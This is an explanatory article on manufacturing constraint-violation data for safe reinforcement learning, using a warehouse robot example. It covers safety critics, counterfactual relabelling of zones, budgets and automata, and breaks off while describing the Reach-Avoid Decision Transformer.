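# Counterfactual and hindsight augmentation of constraint-violation data in reinforcement learning

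## Why manufacture constraint violations from recorded data?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, which are rules the agent must not break. To learn what leads to a violation, the agent needs examples of violations, but most recordings contain few because the people and machines that produced them were trying to avoid them. Counterfactual and hindsight augmentation make more examples from existing recordings, so nobody has to cause new violations to get them.

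For example, a warehouse robot carries bins down an aisle that it shares with a worker pushing a cart. A logger stores the position and velocity of the robot and the cart ten times a second, along with the robot's steering and speed command. After some weeks, the log holds millions of rows and no collisions; the robot and the cart never came closer than 80 centimetres. The engineers want to use this log to build a function that warns the robot before it hits the cart.

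### States, constraints and the safety critic

Each stored snapshot is a *state*, $s$, and each command is an *action*, $a$. A *transition* is a recorded step consisting of a state, the action taken, and the next state $s'$. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that depend only on the present state and action.

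A *constrained* MDP adds cost signals to an MDP. In the standard form, described in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent must maximise expected reward while keeping each expected total cost under a limit. A *constraint* is a rule that marks some states or transitions as violations, and the mark is the *violation label*. The cost can be that label, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this binary cost because yes-or-no labels are easier to supply than graded costs.

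A label of this kind arrives late. Two seconds before a collision every state still carries a 0, and by the time a 1 turns up the bins are on the floor. So the robot also needs a forecast, and the *safety critic* supplies it: a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of a future violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. For a single transition, the training target is

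$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ violates the constraint} \\ \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training nudges $Q(s,a)$ toward $y$, one transition after another. This is a *one-step target*, since it uses one recorded step and takes the rest of the future from the critic's own estimate at the next state. Risk therefore spreads backwards. The last state before a crash learns its danger from the label, the state before that learns it from the critic, and so on up the trajectory. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant violations count for less: with $\gamma = 0.97$, a certain collision on the twentieth step from now scores $0.97^{19}$, or about 0.56. With $\gamma = 1$, and episodes that end at the first violation, $Q$ is the plain probability of ever violating. (Thananjeyan and colleagues attach the label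 to the current state instead of the next one. For a state that is still safe, their critic equals this one times $\gamma$.)

Agents use the critic to filter actions. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) stops the policy from choosing any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In Recovery RL, when the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, control switches to a second policy whose only objective is to reduce the risk.

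Applied to the warehouse log, this recipe makes every target $\gamma$ times the critic's own estimate, because no recorded $s'$ violates a constraint. A critic that outputs zero everywhere matches all of these targets exactly, and it would still do so if the log had another million collision-free rows.

### Why violations are scarce

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that learning to be safe seems to require visiting unsafe states, so they have the agent practice in a separate environment where failure is tolerable. Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recordings of a small number of violations that someone deliberately demonstrated under controlled conditions. Both approaches work when violations are tolerable or someone can stage them.

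When the agent gathers its own data, the shortage of violations gets worse as the policy improves, because a policy that has learned to keep clear of the cart rarely records a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes how, without intervention, the training data drift toward mostly safe samples and the critic forgets failures it had already seen. The paper's remedy is to store unsafe transitions separately, which keeps old violations available for training but cannot add new ones.

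The gap also includes risky actions that the task calls for, which the critic must evaluate at deployment but a cautious policy hardly ever tries. In a manipulation task from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the safety policy may never grasp the bag, yet the critic must later estimate how dangerous it is to drag it along the table.

Synthetic violations can help when recorded ones are scarce, at least in benchmarks. PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to simulate branches from recorded states. Tests on 17 tasks used between 10% and 100% of a benchmark's unsafe data. When unsafe data were scarce, PROCO was consistently and substantially safer than FISOR, a rival method. With all of the unsafe data, choosing between the two methods involved a trade-off between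 reward and safety.

### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that a safer policy produces fewer violations, which worsens the estimate of what is safe, and that the worse estimate then damages the policy. They call this the safety paradox and prove a version of it.

Their object of study is the *feasibility function*, which separates the states from which a policy can respect the constraint forever from those where it cannot. Their main example is $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation starting from state $x$. This is the safety critic again, averaged over the policy's actions and with the label on the current state. Suppose an engineer estimates $F$ by running $K$ independent trajectories from $x$ and averaging. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean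 and variance of $N$, then the first theorem bounds the expected relative error by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma \;+\; (\ln\gamma)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

Both terms grow with the variance. The second term also grows with the mean, because $\gamma^\mu$ shrinks when violations happen later. The second theorem shows that a safer policy has at least as large a variance, where "safer" means that each step is less likely to bring the agent closer to a violation. The upper bound on the error is therefore higher when violations are rarer.

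The assumptions are fairly demanding:

- The policy does eventually violate the constraint from the states in question, after a number of steps with finite mean and variance.
- There is a continuous measure of distance to violation, and a single step can change it only by a bounded amount.
- The states lie far from violation, and the time the agent needs for the first stretch of the approach correlates only weakly with the time for the rest.
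- Under both policies, each step has at least an even chance of reducing the distance.
- The estimate is an average over complete trajectories. The authors argue more informally that the extra variance carries over to one-step targets.

The even-chance condition is the hardest to accept. A warehouse robot that usually steers away from the cart does not satisfy it, so the theorem covers policies that drift toward a violation at different speeds, but not cautious ones. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and the error need not rise when the bound does. The bound is also loose, because its second term does not shrink as $K$ grows, even though an average over more and more independent trajectories converges to the true value.

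Still, in the simplest case, a random walk on a line with the violation $L$ cells to the right, the error itself grows along with the bound as the walker becomes safer. If the walker steps right with probability $p$ and left otherwise, the mean time to violation is $L/(2p-1)$ and the variance is $4p(1-p)L/(2p-1)^3$. (The paper's appendix has $L^2$ in the variance, but it should be $L$ because the stages are independent. The direction of the effect is the same.) With $L = 10$, a reckless walker with $p = 0.9$ needs 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A safer one with $p = 0.6$ needs 50, with a standard deviation of 35. If the walker restarts after each violation, the share of steps that end in one falls from 8% to 2%. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the standard deviation of $\gamma^N$ across trajectories, relative to its mean, rises from about 8% to about 61%.

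The proposed solution, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to violate the constraint while staying close to the first. When the running share of feasible states passes 95%, the second policy collects half of the data, and the algorithm reweights its samples to correct for the different behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested this on 14 simulated navigation and locomotion tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds each. Violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every task without the second policy, and adding it raised that share about tenfold in most tasks. In the four tasks where the team compared the feasibility estimates with the true values, the errors clustered much more tightly around zero when the second policy was used.

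Averaged over all 14 tasks, the method also had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms compared. On PointGoal, violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09. On PointPush, however, a penalty-based baseline did better, with 0.38 against the method's 0.44. More violations did not always help. When the team lowered the activation threshold from 95% to 50%, so that the violating policy ran more often, average normalised cost over eight tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.020, possibly because the data had shifted too far from the main policy's own behaviour.

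Those extra violations all happened in a simulator, where they hurt nobody. The warehouse engineers have a log but no simulator they would trust to reproduce a worker with a cart, so if they want violations, they have to make them from the rows in the log.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Whether a manufactured row is any good is a causal question, usually expressed using a *structural causal model*. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines this as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its causes and the background variables. For one step in the warehouse, the next state is $s' = f(s,a,u)$, where the noise term $u$ covers everything the log leaves out, such as a slippery patch of floor or a worker's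 glance over the shoulder. An *intervention* overrides one of the functions and leaves the others unchanged, for example by setting the action to "brake" regardless of what the policy would have chosen.

The literature uses "counterfactual" in two senses. The first is a question about a past event, such as what would have happened if a robot that kept its speed and passed a cart without hitting it had braked instead. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the answer by a three-step procedure: infer the noise consistent with what occurred, change the action, and recompute the outcome with that same noise. Both versions of the episode share the same luck, as *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a patient whose blood sugar rises after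 insulin. This response is rare, so it provides information about the patient on that occasion, which a counterfactual about a different dose should use.

In the other, much weaker sense, a counterfactual transition is an unrecorded one that the same dynamics could have produced. It has a new state and action, and its next state follows the true probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses the word this way for unseen but causally valid samples. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) does too, using the term "counterfactual query" but giving the formula for an intervention. Despite its similar title, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (2020) follows the three-step procedure with inferred noise.

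The distinction matters because data can settle only the weaker kind. Suppose that from some tight spot the robot would hit the cart with probability 0.3 if it kept its speed and 0.1 if it braked. Let $u$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let keeping speed cause a collision when $u < 0.3$. In model A, braking causes a collision when $u < 0.1$, so it fails only when keeping speed would have failed too. In model B, braking causes a collision when $u > 0.9$, when keeping speed would have been safe (perhaps the worker did not expect a sudden stop). Both models give the same collision probabilities, but they differ on what braking would have done in an episode where the robot kept its speed without a collision, so that $u$ was at least 0.3. Braking would never have caused a collision there under model A, but would have done so in one case out of seven under model B.

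A and B can't be distinguished from a log, however long, because each run reveals the outcome of only one action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, construct a similar pair with four possible next states and conclude that choosing between them requires an untestable assumption. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove more generally that recorded data determine the distribution of outcomes for each action, but not how the outcomes of different actions are related within one situation.

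### What the critic needs

A safety critic never asks how they go together. Its correct value is an average,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\,c(s') + (1-c(s'))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

where $c(s')$ is the violation label. The only fact about the world that enters, apart from the label, is $P(s' \mid s,a)$. In the tight spot the critic needs the 0.3 and the 0.1, and models A and B agree on both. A row whose next state follows the true probabilities will do, whether or not it matches the luck of any particular Tuesday.

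The harder kind of counterfactual, about what would have happened in a particular past episode, isn't needed to estimate expected risk because averaging over episodes would give the same result as the simpler kind. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) proved in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that if the causal model is right, counterfactual outcomes averaged over all observed episodes reproduce the ordinary distribution under the intervention. This is because the noise inferred from each episode, pooled over every episode, recovers the original noise distribution. Past-episode counterfactuals have other uses, such as assigning blame or estimating how often a change of action would have made things worse.

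This lets the engineers add whatever states and actions they like. The additions change which states and actions the critic trains on, but if the critic is flexible enough to fit its data, they don't change the value it should learn. The engineers can't choose the next states, however. If they kept only the rows in which the cart happened to swerve toward the robot, $s'$ would no longer follow $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the critic would learn the wrong value.

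The log can violate the same condition. Yang, Sun and Zhao show that recorded transitions reflect the true effect of an action when the record contains everything that influenced the choice of action. If a remote operator drove the robot and kept up speed only after the worker nodded, but the log didn't record the nods, keeping speed near the cart would look harmless in the data. A robot that cannot see nods would then wrongly learn that it is safe to keep its speed there.

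Three augmentation methods are meant to produce valid rows of this weaker kind. *Relabelling* keeps the recorded motion and recomputes the violation labels under a different constraint parameter $\psi$ (the numbers that specify the constraint). For instance, the new $\psi$ might place a forbidden zone across floor that the robot drove over. A *swap* replaces the cart's recorded motion in one transition with its motion from another, so a robot recorded on Monday can be combined with a cart recorded on Thursday. *Boundary perturbation* changes a recorded state, for instance by reducing the 80-centimetre gap to five centimetres or zero, and then labels the result.

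## When can a recorded trajectory be relabelled with a different constraint?

The best-known form of relabelling concerns goals rather than hazards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, but it would also be useful to learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

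"Hindsight Experience Replay" trains a policy and a value function that both take the goal $g$ as an input. After each episode, the algorithm stores every transition several times, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and again with other goals, such as the state in which the episode ended, and recomputes the reward for each copy. In one test, the agent had to turn a string of $n$ bits into a target string by flipping one bit per step, with a reward of −1 for every step on which the two differed. Beyond 40 bits, an agent almost never reaches the target by chance, so it almost never receives a reward other than −1. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but up to 50 bits with it.

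A trajectory can be relabelled with a different goal because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment. A hockey puck, for example, slides the same way wherever the net is. A learner can therefore replay a recorded shot with any goal, provided the learner is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose.

Constraints can be relabelled in the same way as goals. A constraint parameter $\psi$ replaces $g$, and "violated the constraint" replaces "reached the goal". A harmless drive across an empty floor then becomes a violation of any zone an engineer places across its path. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) draws the same parallel with goal relabelling. Its user specifies a constraint with an image of the situation to avoid, and training treats any image in the dataset as a possible constraint.

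### One transition, every constraint

With the constraint parameter as an extra input, the safety critic becomes $Q(s,a,\psi)$, the risk of violating $\psi$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy needs $\psi$ as an input too, because a robot can avoid a zone on purpose only if its policy receives the zone's position. For one recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ the one-step target is

$$y_\psi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ violates } \psi \\ \gamma\, Q(s',a',\psi), \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s',\psi) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

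The argument that this target is valid for every $\psi$ goes as follows.

1. As with any safety critic, the log has to supply only $s'$, because the training code draws $a'$ afresh from the current policy.
2. For the target to be right on average, $s'$ must follow the distribution of next states in a world where $\psi$ applies, $P(s' \mid s,a,\psi)$.
3. The logger recorded $s'$ in a world where $\psi$ did not apply, so the recorded $s'$ is a draw from $P(s' \mid s,a)$.
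4. If $\psi$ has no influence on the dynamics, the two distributions are identical. The recorded $s'$ is then as good a draw as one collected with $\psi$ in force.
5. None of these steps used any property of a particular $\psi$, so the same transition serves for all of them.

The engineers must choose $\psi$ without looking at $s'$, because choosing it in hindsight can bias the estimate when the outcome depended partly on chance. The log must also retain whatever influenced the recorded action, such as the worker's nod.

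Relabelling creates only limited new information. If a slippery patch carried the robot five centimetres too far on one step, every relabelled copy of that step contains the same skid. Each copy's target is correct on average for its own $\psi$, but relabelling one transition with a thousand zones does not average out the skid as collecting a thousand transitions would.

The argument also covers critics that predict a distance instead of a probability. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give their critic a constraint written in plain language, such as an instruction to avoid the wine bottle. Their margin $h(s,\psi)$ is the distance to the named object minus a minimum clearance, so a negative value means failure. The target is

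$$y_\psi = (1-\gamma)\,h(s,\psi) + \gamma \min\{\,h(s,\psi),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a',\psi)\,\},$$

which approximates the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from the next step on. The log again contributes only $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

Now take one four-second drive from the warehouse log. The robot travels straight down the aisle at 1 metre per second, so each of the 40 transitions covers 10 centimetres, from 0 to 4.0 metres. Nobody had marked any forbidden zone. The engineers draw three circles on the map, each with a radius of 50 centimetres, and count the edge as inside. With $\gamma = 0.97$, two of the transitions get these targets:

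| Zone | Centre | Step from 2.4 m to 2.5 m | Last step, from 3.9 m to 4.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on the path, at 3.0 m | 1 | $0.97\,Q(s',a',\psi_A)$ |
| B | 1 m to the side of the path, at 2.0 m | $0.97\,Q(s',a',\psi_B)$ | $0.97\,Q(s',a',\psi_B)$ |
| C | on the path, at 4.8 m | $0.97\,Q(s',a',\psi_C)$ | $0.97\,Q(s',a',\psi_C)$ |

Labelling each of the 40 rows with each of the three zones gives 120 rows. The engineers drop the 11 rows that are labelled with zone A and start inside it, because an episode ends at its first violation. Of the remaining 109, one has a target of 1 and 108 rely on the critic's estimate at the next state. The engineers keep the rows that start beyond zone A because the zone is only a painted circle and doesn't affect how the robot rolls, so these rows also describe a robot that sets out from the far side.

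The original log had no violations in millions of rows, so even one from a single drive is useful. Relabelling can produce more, because any stretch of floor the robot crossed can lie inside some zone.

### Why labels for a whole trajectory go wrong

The engineers could label the drive in a way that looks simpler, by looking ahead in the recording and marking a transition with 1 if the robot enters the zone at any later point. With these whole-trajectory labels, all 25 transitions up to the edge of zone A get a 1, and the labels don't depend on a half-trained critic.

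Most of those labels are wrong for the policy the engineers care about. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so that it needs 25 centimetres to stop from full speed. A policy that receives zone A as an input can let the robot roll to 2.2 metres, then brake and stop at 2.45 metres, just short of the edge. Keeping speed makes entering the zone unavoidable only in the last three steps, so the correct risk for the first 22 transitions is 0, not the 1 that the whole-trajectory label assigns them.

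The label measures how often the *recorded* driver went on to enter the zone. That driver had no reason to brake, since the zone did not exist. If $\beta$ is the policy that produced the log, whole-trajectory labels average to the risk under $\beta$, but the agent needs the risk under $\pi(\cdot \mid s,\psi)$. Relabelling widens the gap between these risks because $\beta$ does not depend on the new constraint.

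The whole-trajectory label can also understate risk. The recording stops 30 centimetres short of zone C with the robot still at full speed. The robot never enters the zone, so the label is 0 throughout, even if the new policy is heading for a shelf beyond zone C and is at real risk of entering the zone.

One-step targets avoid both errors because they take only the first action from the log. The critic estimates what follows if the current policy chooses every later action, and other recordings can supply data on what happens after this one ends. This is why Andrychowicz and colleagues require an off-policy learner.

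Looking ahead over a short window is a compromise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains its critic to predict whether the agent will stay safe for the next $H$ steps, with labels from the trajectories of an exploratory or partly trained policy. In zone A, a three-step window would happen to give exactly the right labels, because nothing the robot does in that time can prevent the violation. A 20-step window would mislabel 17 transitions. But three steps are too few when a violation becomes unavoidable earlier than that, such as when the robot is in a dead-end aisle with a cart coming up behind.

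One-step targets also have a drawback, because they need $Q(s',\text{brake},\psi)$. If nobody in the log ever braked hard, that value is a guess, and training propagates it backwards along the trajectory. Relabelling helps a little if the log contains a hard stop anywhere in the warehouse. When zones are scattered over the floor, one will sometimes land just ahead of that stop, which then becomes an example of stopping in time.

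### When the log does not show the violation

The engineers can relabel a trajectory only if they can compute the new label from the logged data. For a circle on the floor, they need only the robot's position. They could also relabel with a speed limit near the cart, because the log has both velocities. They could not relabel with "do not spill the contents of the bins" or "do not startle the worker".

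If there is video, a vision-language model might supply the missing labels. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 of non-failures from simulated robot manipulation, where a failure meant the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the non-failures. Tabbara and colleagues judged this too unreliable and trained their critic on distances from the simulator instead.

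The missed failures are the obvious problem, but the 4.8% of false alarms would hurt too, because a one-step target treats each of them as the end of the episode. If the errors were independent from frame to frame, a harmless drive of 20 frames would contain at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.952^{20}$, or about 63%. (Errors on neighbouring frames probably go together, which would lower the figure.)

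AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, replaces the label with a similarity score between the current scene and a picture the user supplied. It sets the threshold for a match using a calibration set of scene pairs that people have judged similar, so that the test catches at least a chosen share of true matches. That guarantee covers the similarity score but not the critic trained on it. AnySafe also trains inside a learned world model, a network that predicts the next scene, so its $s'$ is an imagined state and step 3 of the argument holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

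Sometimes the only available judgement is a person's verdict on a whole recording. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) starts from such verdicts, in which a person accepts or rejects a trajectory, or its first part up to some checkpoint, without saying which step was to blame. The method assumes that a violation is irreversible, so once the first part of a trajectory is rejected, the whole trajectory must be rejected too.

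TraCeS then divides the verdict among the steps. A recurrent network reads the trajectory, keeping a summary $h_t$ of the steps so far, and outputs a factor $\hat p_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory has not yet violated the constraint, and training fits these products to the verdicts. Each step's cost is $-\ln \hat p_t$, which is near zero when the step barely changes the estimate. For factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, the product is 0.092 and the costs are 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.05, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total cost. An ordinary constrained learner can use these costs like any others.

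These costs are stand-ins, and they add several kinds of error to the labels.

The learner can assign blame to the wrong step. Swapping the second and third factors above leaves the product unchanged, so this one verdict doesn't show which step was at fault. Only comparison with other trajectories can show that, and checkpoints make the comparison easier. The experiments used simulated tasks where the true total cost had to stay below 25, a limit the learner never saw. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, verdicts at 20-step checkpoints on 1,000 trajectories led to an average cost of 21.3. With a single verdict at the end of each trajectory, the cost was 50.8, even with 5,000 labelled trajectories. On two of the other three tasks, end-only verdicts were enough to keep the cost under the limit.

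Wrong labels also raised the cost on Hopper, a one-legged runner, from 18.0 with clean labels to 33.9 when 5% were wrong and 49.0 when 20% were. The paper describes costs as near or below the limit for noise rates up to 10%, which describes the Hopper result too favourably, though costs on that task varied a great deal between runs.

Another error makes the agent too cautious. The method aims for a certain share of acceptable trajectories, say 90%, but for mathematical convenience it constrains the average *logarithm* of the acceptance probability, which can never exceed the logarithm of the average. Suppose a policy's trajectories have an estimated acceptance probability of 1 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the rest. The average is 0.95, which meets the target, but the average logarithm is −0.23, below the required $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$, so the method treats the policy as unsafe. Low and colleagues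 prove that the average logarithm gets closer to the logarithm of the average as the spread of the probabilities shrinks. This caution is relative to the network's own estimates and gives no protection where those are wrong.

Relabelling is also harder here because the cost of a step depends on the summary $h_t$ as well as on the state and action. A one-step target is therefore valid only if $h_t$ is part of the critic's input, as it is in TraCeS. The learned costs also reflect the one rule that the labellers had in mind. If their idea of acceptable driving changes, somebody has to judge recordings again, whereas moving a painted circle takes a line of code.

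### Forbidden zones and solid obstacles

Step 4 of the argument required that $\psi$ not affect the motion, and a painted circle meets that requirement. The next case keeps the recorded drive but replaces zone A with a stack of pallets of the same size in the same position.

Nothing changes up to 2.4 metres. The next step would bring the robot into contact with the pallets, so it violates the constraint and gets a target of 1. The recorded next state is wrong, since the robot would have bounced, stopped or toppled the stack, but this does no harm because a target of 1 doesn't depend on the next state.

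The steps after first contact cannot be used as a continuation of the drive, because in the log the robot moves at 1 metre per second through a metre of solid pallets and out the far side. If a violation ends the episode, the engineers discard these steps anyway. If the episode instead continues and each step in contact adds one unit of constraint cost, a critic trained on the uncut recording would learn that hitting the pallets adds 11 units and takes a little over a second, after which the robot proceeds to its shelf undamaged. The recording is still usable up to and including first contact. A later step that starts well clear of the pallets may also be valid as a fresh start from that spot, provided the state includes everything that a collision would have changed.

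A few practical points follow:

- Contact can fall between two rows of the log. The robot moves 10 centimetres per step, so a 4-centimetre post can slip between consecutive states, and the test has to cover the whole path swept by the robot's body.
- The first contact may not be the robot's. If the worker pushed the cart through the spot where the pallets now stand, the recording ends there too.
- Some effects of a solid object come before contact. Pallets block the robot's view, and a worker would steer around them. If the critic takes raw laser readings instead of positions, the engineers must draw the pallets into those readings.

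A line of work on robot navigation avoids even the first contact with an obstacle. In *Motion Planners Learned from Geometric Hallucination*, Xiao, Liu and Stone (2020) take a motion that a robot made in open space and look for an arrangement of obstacles in which that motion would have been the best plan. They call this hallucination. Usually many arrangements leave the same plan optimal, as *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2020) illustrates. That paper assumes that each command has a deterministic effect, and it projects the imagined obstacles onto the robot's sensors. *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) extends the approach to obstacles that are present only part of the time, and penalises any overlap between an obstacle and the recorded path.

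Keeping the obstacles off the recorded path keeps the motion physically possible, which a motion planner needs in its training data. But the new data then contain no collisions, so the worst examples they provide for a safety critic are near misses.

Tabbara and colleagues avoid this problem differently. In two of their tasks, the milk box, the wine bottle and the book are solid objects that stay on the table throughout, and the constraint only determines which ones the robot must not touch. Collisions therefore follow the same physics under every $\psi$, and a recorded bump into the bottle is a violation under one instruction but not under another. A single critic learned some of this distinction. In one task, when the underlying controller steered toward an object, the robot touched it in 74% of runs if the instruction did not name it and in 26% if it did. In the warehouse, this would mean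 relabelling only with pallets that were actually present.

### Budgets and automata

So far $\psi$ has stayed fixed during an episode. Many safety rules depend on history, though, and relabelling can handle those if the relevant history fits into an extra variable $x$ that the critic takes as an input. Two conditions replace the earlier one:

$$P(s' \mid s,a,x) = P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad x' = g(x,s,a,s') \ \text{ for a known function } g.$$

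Engineers can replay a recorded transition from any value of the extra variable $x$, provided that $x$ does not affect the motion and they can compute its next value $x'$ from the recorded transition. For a fixed zone, $x = \psi$ and $x' = x$.

A violation *budget* is the simplest case that changes over time. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state and update it by

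$$z' = \frac{z - \ell(s,a)}{\gamma_\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the safety cost of the step and $\gamma_\ell$ is a discount for later costs. Dividing by $\gamma_\ell$ keeps the budget in the units of the current step. The agent violates the constraint when $z$ falls below zero, and from then on every step costs it a large penalty. By drawing the starting budget at random, Sootla and colleagues can train one policy for a whole range of budgets.

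Suppose the warehouse allows each robot 30 steps, or three seconds, in the pedestrian lane per trip, with no discounting. Each recorded step in the lane costs 1. If a step is replayed with a budget of 30, 29 remains and the step is harmless, but with a budget of 0, the remainder is −1 and the step is a violation. Replaying the log with different budgets therefore produces violations even if no robot ever overstayed, as long as some robots used the lane.

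In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) replay recorded transitions with random budgets. They first train a cost critic on the original data to estimate the least future cost after each recorded action, then draw only budgets at least that large. Every new row therefore shows an agent that can still stay within its budget, which suits a policy meant to seek reward inside the safe region. On 21 Safety Gym tasks, the average cost was 0.57 of the limit. Of the four rival methods, only CAPS also averaged below the limit, at 0.76, with a slightly lower reward. A critic that must recognise overspending would also need transitions labelled with smaller budgets.

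Chance complicates the use of budgets. Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the least possible future cost is 0 or to one where it is 10. The expected cost is 5, so a budget of 5 permits the action. Plain subtraction leaves 5 in either case, and after the bad outcome no available action fits. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update,

$$\delta' = V^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

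where $\delta$ is their budget and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the least expected future costs from a state and from a state and action. Without discounting, this leaves 0 after the good outcome and 10 after the bad one. The agent then always has a permitted action and stays within the original budget on average, though a single unlucky run can spend 10. Sootla and colleagues want the limit to hold in every run, so for them plain subtraction is the right bookkeeping. It also has the advantage that it uses only recorded quantities, whereas in practice $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are learned estimates whose errors enter every new row. Many variants exist. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several, including one that adjusts the budget on a schedule during training.

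Other rules concern the order of events. For example, a robot that has visited the chemicals bay must pass the wash station before it enters the food aisle. An *automaton* can express this rule with three states: clean, contaminated and violated. Visiting the chemicals bay moves the automaton from clean to contaminated, passing the wash station moves it back to clean, and entering the food aisle while contaminated moves it to violated.

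Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, developed the corresponding replay method for rewards. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks events in the environment and determines the reward at each step. In one example, an agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office, but the episode ends without reward if the agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it. After each real step, their method stores one copy of the transition for every state of the machine, with the reward and next machine state that would have followed from that state. They call these copies counterfactual experiences. An agent that enters the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there when it has coffee.

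In the warehouse, a clean robot enters the food aisle hundreds of times a day. Each entry becomes a violation when it is replayed from the contaminated state, even though no contaminated robot ever entered the aisle.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy when the value function is a table and the agent keeps visiting every state and action. They do so by observing that each synthetic experience still follows $p(s' \mid s,a)$, as in steps 3 and 4. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the underlying condition that using a reward machine does not alter the environment's dynamics.

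A finite automaton cannot count without limit. It could track the 30-step allowance with 31 states for the steps remaining and one for the violation, but a cost that takes arbitrary real values needs a budget variable. The critic can use both methods together by taking a zone, a budget and an automaton state as inputs.

The condition on the dynamics is easy to break by accident, because automaton states often correspond to physical differences. A little solvent on the wheels hardly affects braking, so "contaminated" doesn't break the condition unless there is a lot of it. "Loaded" does, because a robot carrying 200 kilograms of bins needs a longer distance to stop. Suppose the rule forbids loaded robots from taking the ramp, and the engineers replay an empty robot's descent from the loaded state. The violation label is correct, but on every other stretch of floor, where the replayed step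 is legal and the target relies on $s'$, the critic would learn an empty robot's braking distance and apply it to a loaded one. The fix is to record the load as part of $s$ and to replay a transition only from automaton states that agree with it.

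## How well do agents avoid hazards after training on relabelled trajectories?

A relabelled transition can be correct but not useful, so the labels also need to be tested on an agent that has hazards to avoid. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, trained an agent on recordings of purely random motion, with every goal and hazard added after the recording. They then measured how often the agent reached new goals and how much time it spent in new *avoid-regions*, the parts of the state space that its user tells it not to enter.

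### The Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer

Their agent, the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT), has no safety critic, reward or cost function. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it learns to predict the next action in a recording from the states and actions so far. Before each trajectory it reads a prompt made of separate tokens:

$$p = (z,\ i_b,\ b_1,\dots,b_n,\ i_g,\ g,\ e).$$

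- The success token $z$ is 1 if the trajectory stays outside every avoid-region and 0 if it enters at least one.
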